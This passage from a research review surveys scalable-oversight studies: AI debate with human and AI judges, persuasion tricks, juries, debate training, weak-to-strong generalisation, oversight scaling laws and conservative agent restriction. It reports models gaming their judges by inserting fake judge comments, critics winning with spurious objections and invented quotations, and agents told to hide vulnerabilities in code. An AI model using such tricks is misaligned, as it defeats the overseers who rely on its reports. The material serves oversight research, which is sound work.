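Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the stronger models mostly fall on one side of the split, so general ability could explain part of it. In the three successful pairings, the judges scored within three points of the critic, so a developer could have got nearly the same labels by asking the critic directly. This worked because the critic was not rewarded for misleading anyone. A critic rewarded for winning might raise convincing objections to correct answers, and then the judge's own ability would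 matter much more.

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge their debates. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy was 13% before the debate and 8% after it, so the debate did not correct the belief. This result may reveal little about how models revise their own beliefs, because the instructions told the judge both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

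### Tricks that move the verdict

In the experiments so far, both debaters had similar instructions and similar skill, so they probably used any persuasive tricks about equally. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave such tricks to only one debater. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and another an innocent suspect, and a person who hadn't read the story decided between them.

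For each story, the researchers wrote an ordinary debate, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement. Some versions relied on anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what we hear first. Others were longer than necessary, used professional-sounding jargon or contained logical fallacies. The researchers gave each trick to the debater accusing the real culprit in some debates and to the debater accusing someone else in others, so they could separate the effect of the trick from the effect of being right.

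Across 369 participants, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with an uncertainty interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If 60% of people would identify the culprit in an ordinary debate, a shift of that size would raise the figure to about 69% when the honest side used the tricks and lower it to about 51% when the dishonest side did. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the experiment doesn't show which of them worked.

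The size of the shift depends on how the researchers chose the debates. They showed each manipulated debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. They rewrote the debates that failed this test. The 8.6-point shift is therefore an estimate for tricks already selected to work on AI judges, and an average jargon-filled argument might have a smaller effect. This selection is realistic in one respect, though, because training a debater to win also reinforces whatever persuades the judge.

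The opponent also had no chance to respond, because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's words as they were in the ordinary debate. A live opponent could have pointed out a fallacy or translated the jargon, and debate relies on such replies. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these tricks when nobody exposes them, but not how much a good opponent could reduce their effect.

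### Would a jury do better?

If one judge is unreliable, a developer could ask several and take a majority vote. Three independent judges who are each right 65% of the time produce a correct majority with probability

$$0.65^3 + 3 \times 0.65^2 \times 0.35 = 0.72$$

If seven independent judges are each right 65% of the time, their majority vote is right 80% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy if each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge is right 45% of the time, the majority vote is right only 43% of the time with three judges and 39% with seven.

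Carro and colleagues combined their participants' verdicts into group votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and 65.3% was the highest final accuracy of any protocol in the study. Both gains after debate are significant and look larger than the 16-point gain for individuals.

Much of this comes from the debate, not the voting. Individuals in the same pool were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so a simple majority added only a point or two. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would have been right 67% of the time. The larger gain is partly due to a lower starting point. Slightly fewer than half of the individuals were right before the debate, and voting tends to lower the accuracy of such a group.

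Letting people discuss the case before the final verdict didn't help either. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2% in human groups. It rose from 54.3% to 57.1% when each person deliberated with two AI models, but the increase wasn't significant.

Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion, while panels of seven copies of Sonnet 4 did not improve. The judges on the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the experiment can't show whether the mix of models or of personalities caused the improvement.

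Voting helps little when judges make the same mistakes. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models that checked solutions against known answers. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time. Three judges of about that accuracy with independent errors would have reached 97%, so these models must have made mostly the same mistakes.

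Shared errors are especially dangerous when someone can look for them. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots, and that juries help only if the jurors' errors are fairly independent. Voudouris and colleagues call exploiting such blind spots "judge hacking" in a 2026 paper, which Carro and colleagues discuss. AISI, where Voudouris works, lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible sources of systematic error.

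Suppose people are right 65% of the time on a random sample of debates but only 45% of the time when the argument depends on compound probabilities. From the sample, a developer using the arithmetic above would expect a jury of three to be right 72% of the time. A dishonest debater who can steer any dispute toward compound probabilities would face a jury that is right 43% of the time, and adding jurors would lower that figure further. The experiments by Carro and colleagues don't test this, because their debaters defended fixed statements and had not learned what the judges get wrong. A jury chosen for varied expertise might include someone who handles probabilities well, but that person would still have to outvote or persuade the others.

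### Why the results differ

The studies disagree most about AI judges. Debate helped these judges in the experiments with hidden stories, in three of Elasky and colleagues' five pairings, and in only a few of Carro and colleagues' settings. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. An AI judge that hasn't seen a story can do little better than guess, so a quotation helps a lot. The AI judges in their study had probably seen the relevant facts in training, since most of the larger ones were right at least about 85% of the time before any debate. These judges had little to gain from true arguments, and false ones could still mislead them.

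The difference in ability between judge and debaters probably matters too. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. This fits the fall in Gemma's accuracy, since Gemma may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. It may also fit the fall in Sonnet 4's accuracy, since Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them. It fits the human judges less well, because they knew much less about the topics than the debaters did and still improved. Carro and colleagues did not deliberately vary the difference in ability, and they call this explanation tentative. The test that Elasky and colleagues propose is easier to apply, because a developer can measure whether the critic outperforms the judge on a sample of questions with known answers.

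The choice of baseline also affects how good debate looks. If a judge always believes a lone consultant, the judge's accuracy equals the consultant's. That accuracy is 50% when researchers assign the consultant's position at random, as in both experiments with people's prior beliefs, and 74% when the consultant defends its own answers and is right as often as Qwen3.5-122B was on the programming tasks. The second baseline is much harder for debate to beat, so debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy on COVID-19 claims is hard to compare with the results on code. People's improvement over their own first answers, about seven points, is more informative.

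The detective experiment doesn't contradict the studies in which people improved, because debate can raise average accuracy even if each verdict still depends partly on style. If both sides use the same tricks equally well, the effects may cancel out, unless the tricks help false answers more than true ones. That is plausible because a debater with good evidence needs them less. Liu and colleagues tested whether tricks help whichever side uses them, and did not let both sides use them at once.

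None of these four experiments used debaters that had been trained to win over the judges they faced. Such training would give debaters many chances to discover what persuades a judge, though in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) Kenton and colleagues report that it can also make models less prone to reward hacking. An experiment that kept the same questions and judges, and changed only whether evidence was hidden or only whether debaters were trained, would show much more clearly which of these differences matter.

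## Does oversight hold up under training and as models pull ahead of their judges?

A judge who assesses an untrained model well may do much worse once the model has trained on the judge's verdicts, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. A critic could help by exposing the model's tricks, but training also gives the critic many chances to find its own tricks.

Early attempts to train debaters used questions about stories and made the debaters argue for the wrong answer half the time. One attempt in 2023 did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then claimed the first significant improvement. Neither study showed whether training through debate could improve a model's own answers.

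### Training a generator and a critic against a fixed judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), using competition mathematics problems with known answers. They trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, both to write solutions as the generator and to argue against them as the critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and decided whether the final answer was right. The researchers never updated this judge, which could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

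The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six of them accepted the answer, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These rewards did not depend on the known answers, which the researchers used only for measurement. For comparison, they also trained the same model without a critic and, in a separate run, with the known answers as a verifiable reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
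|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the known answers:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

This percentage is uncertain because the researchers trained with the known answers only once, compared with three runs for the baseline and four for debate. If that run had peaked one point higher, the percentage would be 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. The researchers also estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the estimate treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

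### Why a steady judge matters more than two points

Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked early at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, the same overoptimisation that affects learned reward models. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Comparing the two peaks understates the critic's benefit, because a developer would need the correct answers to know when to stop training the baseline, and could then train on those answers directly. Without the answers, the developer would see only the rising reward and have no reason to stop.

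Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts $a$ right answers and rejects $b$, and accepts $c$ wrong answers and rejects $d$, it is

$$\frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Suppose a generator gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.70 and the coefficient is 0.52. Later the generator still gets 70 right, but the judge accepts 68 of those and 27 of the 30 wrong answers. The average reward rises to 0.95 and the coefficient falls to 0.15. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

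The transcripts show how the baseline fooled the judge. Its generator began to insert comments on its own solutions, written as if by the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also declared problems flawed and wrote in a very authoritative tone. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The generator trained with a critic did not learn to impersonate the judge or a critic, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem.

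These tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training data, the model that learned from known answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The model that learned from the judge had a smaller gap in reward between the two. A phrase that fools the judge on a geometry problem will probably fool it on algebra too, so a few exploitable tasks could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

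Debate's stability may come partly from slower learning, which could delay reward hacking even if the critic did nothing. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, because training two players at once is less stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. A further test makes slower learning unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge held up worst with no critic, better with a critic, and best when the generator could also answer the critic. With that extra turn, the generator became nearly as accurate as it did under the stronger judge without the extra turn.

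Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking than in the baseline. Requiring short numbered steps, so that the judge could check each one, lowered the generator's peak accuracy and ended in worse hacking. The researchers suggest that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

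In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote much longer replies and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards long text. The team's blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adds that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. This would be expected if the judge rejected nearly everything, because right and wrong solutions would then earn almost the same reward, leaving the generator little to learn from.

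Limiting the critic's visible reply to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse. The critic could still reason privately at any length. But an error deep in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic that cannot explain it may fail to persuade the judge. Even within the limits, the critic did not behave as the researchers had hoped. It pointed out real gaps, but it also quibbled over wording, used bold type and capitals, and told the judge that solutions contained catastrophic flaws.

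Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. In one version of the prompt, the researchers told it that its duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to find the strongest evidence against the generator. Both critics earned reward only when the judge rejected the answer. Training also taught the generator to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. Prompting a model to give wrong answers is a mild test of misalignment, though, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might not recover so easily.

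The researchers accept some dishonesty from the critic because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer. In the blog post, they compare it to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. Accepting this dishonesty is defensible as long as the judge can tell a strong case from a weak one. In a separate test, they trained the critic with the known answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge, so it could often recognise an error that it could not get the judge to accept.

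### Why critics exploited the judge in another experiment

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a different outcome. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this reward hacking got worse during training.

A generator can improve while its judge gets worse, because what it learns depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and after the critic's training accepts 40% and 10%. It now rejects most right answers, but being right still raises the generator's expected reward by 0.3. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge accepted only 2% and 1%, that advantage would fall to 0.01. Kenton and colleagues saw something closer to this before they limited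 the critic.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to task difficulty. The model that Wells and colleagues started with could already solve most of their easier problems, and the judge could already assess most of the answers. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. If 95 of 100 solutions are right, a critic can win honestly only five times and has to mislead the judge to win more often. If 65 are right, the critic has 35 real errors to find, so looking for them is more rewarding.

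This probably explains some of the difference, but the word limit seems at least as important. Kenton and colleagues' critic exploited the judge on the harder problems too until they restricted the critic, and they now think hacking the judge is the default result of debate training. The judge's ability also matters, since their weakened judge was easily swayed by a critic that invented quotations from the generator's solution. The two experiments differed in models, problems and training method. Running both sets of problems with and without a word limit would separate these explanations, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

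Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic must learn alongside the generator. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by repeatedly sampling answers and keeping the best. Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. If a fixed critic is enough, developers could avoid the hardest part of debate training, which is keeping two learning players in balance.

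In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained agents in the prover-estimator version of debate with rewards designed to match the theory's assumptions, and they still report misaligned incentives.

### Can a strong model learn from a weaker supervisor?

Debate is meant to improve the judge's verdicts. Researchers who study weak-to-strong generalisation instead accept that the supervisor makes mistakes and test whether a stronger model can learn the right behaviour anyway. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed using a small model in place of the human supervisor, so that researchers could study the problem before any model was far more capable than people.

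They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out what it could do with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered is

$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

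If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. This figure changes considerably with the starting point. Kenton and colleagues measured from the baseline without a critic. Burns and colleagues would start from the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, and by that measure debate recovered 76% of the gap, while the baseline without a critic recovered 56% at its peak.

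Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family in three settings: 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting preferences, the task closest to RLHF, and no method worked consistently across all three settings.

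The hopeful explanation is that the strong student model can already do the task, and the labels only have to indicate which task to do. But training rewards the student for matching every label, including the wrong ones. EleutherAI points out that a student that matched all of them would recover none of the gap.

Whether the student copies the supervisor's mistakes depends on whether it can predict them. Suppose a supervisor checks whether software changes are safe and is right 80% of the time. If its mistakes are random, a student that learns to judge safety correctly will match 80% of the labels, and no other rule will do better on new cases, so the student can end up almost always right. Now suppose instead that the supervisor is wrong only about changes that remove a safeguard nobody mentioned. These make up 20% of the cases, and it calls all of them safe. A student that learns to call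 them safe too will match 100% of the labels, while one that judges safety correctly will match only 80%, so training pushes the student towards the mistake.

Later theory mostly attributes the gains to something that stops the student from copying the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations into three kinds: the student may be able to represent more than the teacher, its training may constrain it more strongly, or the developer may stop training before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes related results in which the gain grows with the "misfit", or how far the student's predictions depart from the teacher's.

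The gain can be large in simple models. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive a case in which the student's error shrinks in proportion to the square of the teacher's. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. Under other conditions, they find that the improvement is smaller or disappears. Their networks have two layers and learn a mathematically convenient target, so the result shows what is possible but doesn't predict how much a language model would gain.

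A developer who can choose between supervisors should therefore consider what kind of mistakes they make as well as how many. A supervisor that is 85% accurate but always misses the same fault may produce a worse student than one that is 80% accurate with scattered errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a version of this for a simple type of student. Weighting supervisors by their own errors, without considering which ones the student will inherit, can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting. But a developer needs some correct labels to find out which errors the student inherits.

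Misfit is a poor substitute for those labels. When a student disagrees with its supervisor, a developer cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether the student has corrected one of the supervisor's mistakes or learned something the supervisor would rightly reject.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiments may be too optimistic. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because it will have trained on so much of their writing. GPT-4 had no comparable exposure to a small model's mistakes, so it was less likely to copy them. The large models' pretraining data also included examples of people doing these tasks well. Knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to bring out with flawed labels.

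### Measuring oversight against a gap in ability

A developer planning to use these methods would want to know how quickly oversight fails as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ in a particular game and the model it oversees has rating $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

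$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in an oversight game wins 9% of the time. But a 400-point gap in general ability may be larger or smaller in a particular game. Engels and colleagues therefore had many models play both sides of four games and compared their ratings in each game with their general ratings on Chatbot Arena. They fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points.

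| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that a model planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The success rate for debate is evidence that the judge adds very little at this gap, because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time. The rates for the other games are far lower, but a player acting at random would almost never win those. More encouragingly, judges' ratings rose with general ability on most of the question sets, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. Stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, though they hid those backdoors no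 better than weaker models did.

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The estimates are already based on the developer using the best number of steps.

Nesting works best where oversight is already fairly easy, because whether more steps help depends on which side the game favours. Suppose the overseer is 400 points behind its opponent in general ability, and general ability helps both sides equally. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. Three steps bring the total down to 56%, because the added risk of another step outweighs the benefit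 of a smaller gap. If the game favours neither side, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps fail independently. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* warns that models used to shape their successors could pass on their blind spots. An overseer might then miss the same flaw as the one before it, and some of the later checks would add less protection than the formula assumes.

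Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and told the models to deceive instead of training them to. Their debaters always opposed each other, but capable models might cooperate against the judge. Chatbot Arena ratings also measure ability imperfectly, since they reflect what users like. The percentages are better read as a demonstration of how to measure oversight than as forecasts of how often it would fail in a real company.

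### Restricting an agent when its overseers are weak

A developer who can't make the overseers stronger could limit what the agent may do instead. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method for this. At each step the agent lists possible actions and gives each a usefulness score $U(a)$. One of them, $a_0$, must be a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a person. Several weaker overseers also score every action. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which their scores differ from their scores for the fallback:

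$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest $U(a) - \lambda \Delta(a)$, where $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent must be. The overseers don't need to agree about what is good, as long as their scores reflect that an action is unusual.

Suppose a coding agent can submit a thorough change with usefulness 0.9 and penalty 1.5, a moderate one with 0.6 and 0.3, or a minimal fallback with 0.2 and no penalty. With $\lambda = 0$ it submits the thorough change. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the three options score 0.15, 0.45 and 0.20, so it submits the moderate one. With $\lambda = 1.5$ it submits the minimal fallback.

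The developer sets a target rate of harm $\alpha$ and doesn't have to choose $\lambda$ in advance. After each action, a program observes the harm $\ell$, here 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a safe one. It then changes $\lambda$ by $\eta(\ell - \alpha)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to reverse the increase from one harmful action, which is how the method keeps harm to about one action in 20.

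The guarantee follows from this rule. Above some level $\bar\lambda$, the penalties outweigh any gain in usefulness and the agent always takes the fallback, which causes no harm. So $\lambda$ can never rise more than one step above $\bar\lambda$. Since every harmful action raises it, there is a limit on how many can occur. If $\lambda$ starts at $\lambda_0$, the share of harmful actions among the first $T$ is at most

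$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

If $\bar\lambda = 2$ and $\lambda_0 = 0$, the agent takes fewer than eight more harmful actions than the 5% target allows, however long it runs. This limits the share of harmful actions to 7.6% after 300 actions and about 5.1% after 10,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

This strong guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The fallback must always be available and harmless, which is hard to arrange when an agent is halfway through an operation. The overseers must score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback. Most importantly, someone must find out after each action whether it did harm. Overman and Bayati show that the method tolerates delays and random errors in these reports. It does not tolerate harm that people consistently miss. If reviewers notice only half of the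 harmful actions, the program will hold the reported rate at 5% while the real rate is 10%. Deleting the refund safeguard would count as a safe action and make the agent slightly less cautious.

The guarantee also covers a long-run average, so Overman and Bayati consider it poorly suited to rare catastrophes. A system could meet a 5% target and still take a harmful action that cannot be undone.

The researchers used 300 real software problems to test how much usefulness was lost. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each problem, and half of the time the researchers told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each fix, seeing only the change and four random files from the project.

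| Target rate of harm | Fixes with a hidden vulnerability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal fix | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No restriction | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but at the 5% target the agent solved only half as many problems as it did without restriction. Most of the safety in this test seems to have come from choosing the thorough fix less often, and little from the overseers recognising which thorough fixes were dangerous. A developer could ignore the overseers, pick the thorough fix at random 9% of the time and use the minimal fix otherwise. That would also put vulnerabilities in about 5% of the submitted fixes, and it would solve about 13.5% of the problems, compared with 14.3% for the full method, a difference of two or three problems out of 300.

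The overseers did better in a text-based adventure game that scores ethical violations. At a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps with no loss of reward. The average reward was 55.5, while a random mixture of unrestricted play and the safest actions would have averaged about 46. The method also adapted when the researchers raised the share of sabotaged fixes from 20% to 80% partway through the software test. Harm stayed within about two percentage points of the target, while a system based on majority votes allowed far more harm. In both experiments, though, the program received reliable feedback on whether each action had done harm, either from the researchers' records or from a model as strong as the agent.

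### Tasks without known answers

These experiments relied on known answers to different degrees, which affects what a developer can reuse. Overman and Bayati's method needs reports of harm for as long as the agent runs. Burns and colleagues needed correct labels to train the weak supervisor and to measure the gap. Kenton and colleagues' training needed no correct labels, so a developer could use it for any question an AI judge can give a verdict on, such as the quality of a research plan. The developer would see the critic winning nearly every debate without knowing whether the judge's verdicts were becoming less accurate.

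Debate may work less well on such tasks. Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to find it harder to tell sound arguments from flattering or merely plausible ones when there is no definite answer. Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic helps only when it is better than the judge and the judge checks its claims. They leave open whether this holds beyond code and puzzles.

Mathematics may have been harder to judge than the refund software in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and flawed reasoning can still reach a right answer. Exposing a gap in the proof therefore didn't settle the question, and the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself. With the refund software, a critic who points to the deleted safeguard has shown that the work is faulty.

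In the blog post, the researchers suggest training with small models and measuring the results with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. This would catch tricks that work only on the weaker judge used in training, but it would miss any weakness both judges share. Shared weaknesses are likely if the judges learned from similar data.

A developer could also have experts check a sample of the judge's verdicts periodically during training. With 200 verdicts per check, a fall in the judge's accuracy from 80% to 70% would be a little over two standard errors, enough to suggest a problem. To detect the two-point difference between debate and the baseline, experts would have to check about 3,500 answers from each model. Expert checks are therefore practical for noticing that a judge is failing, but much less so for choosing between two methods that both seem to work.
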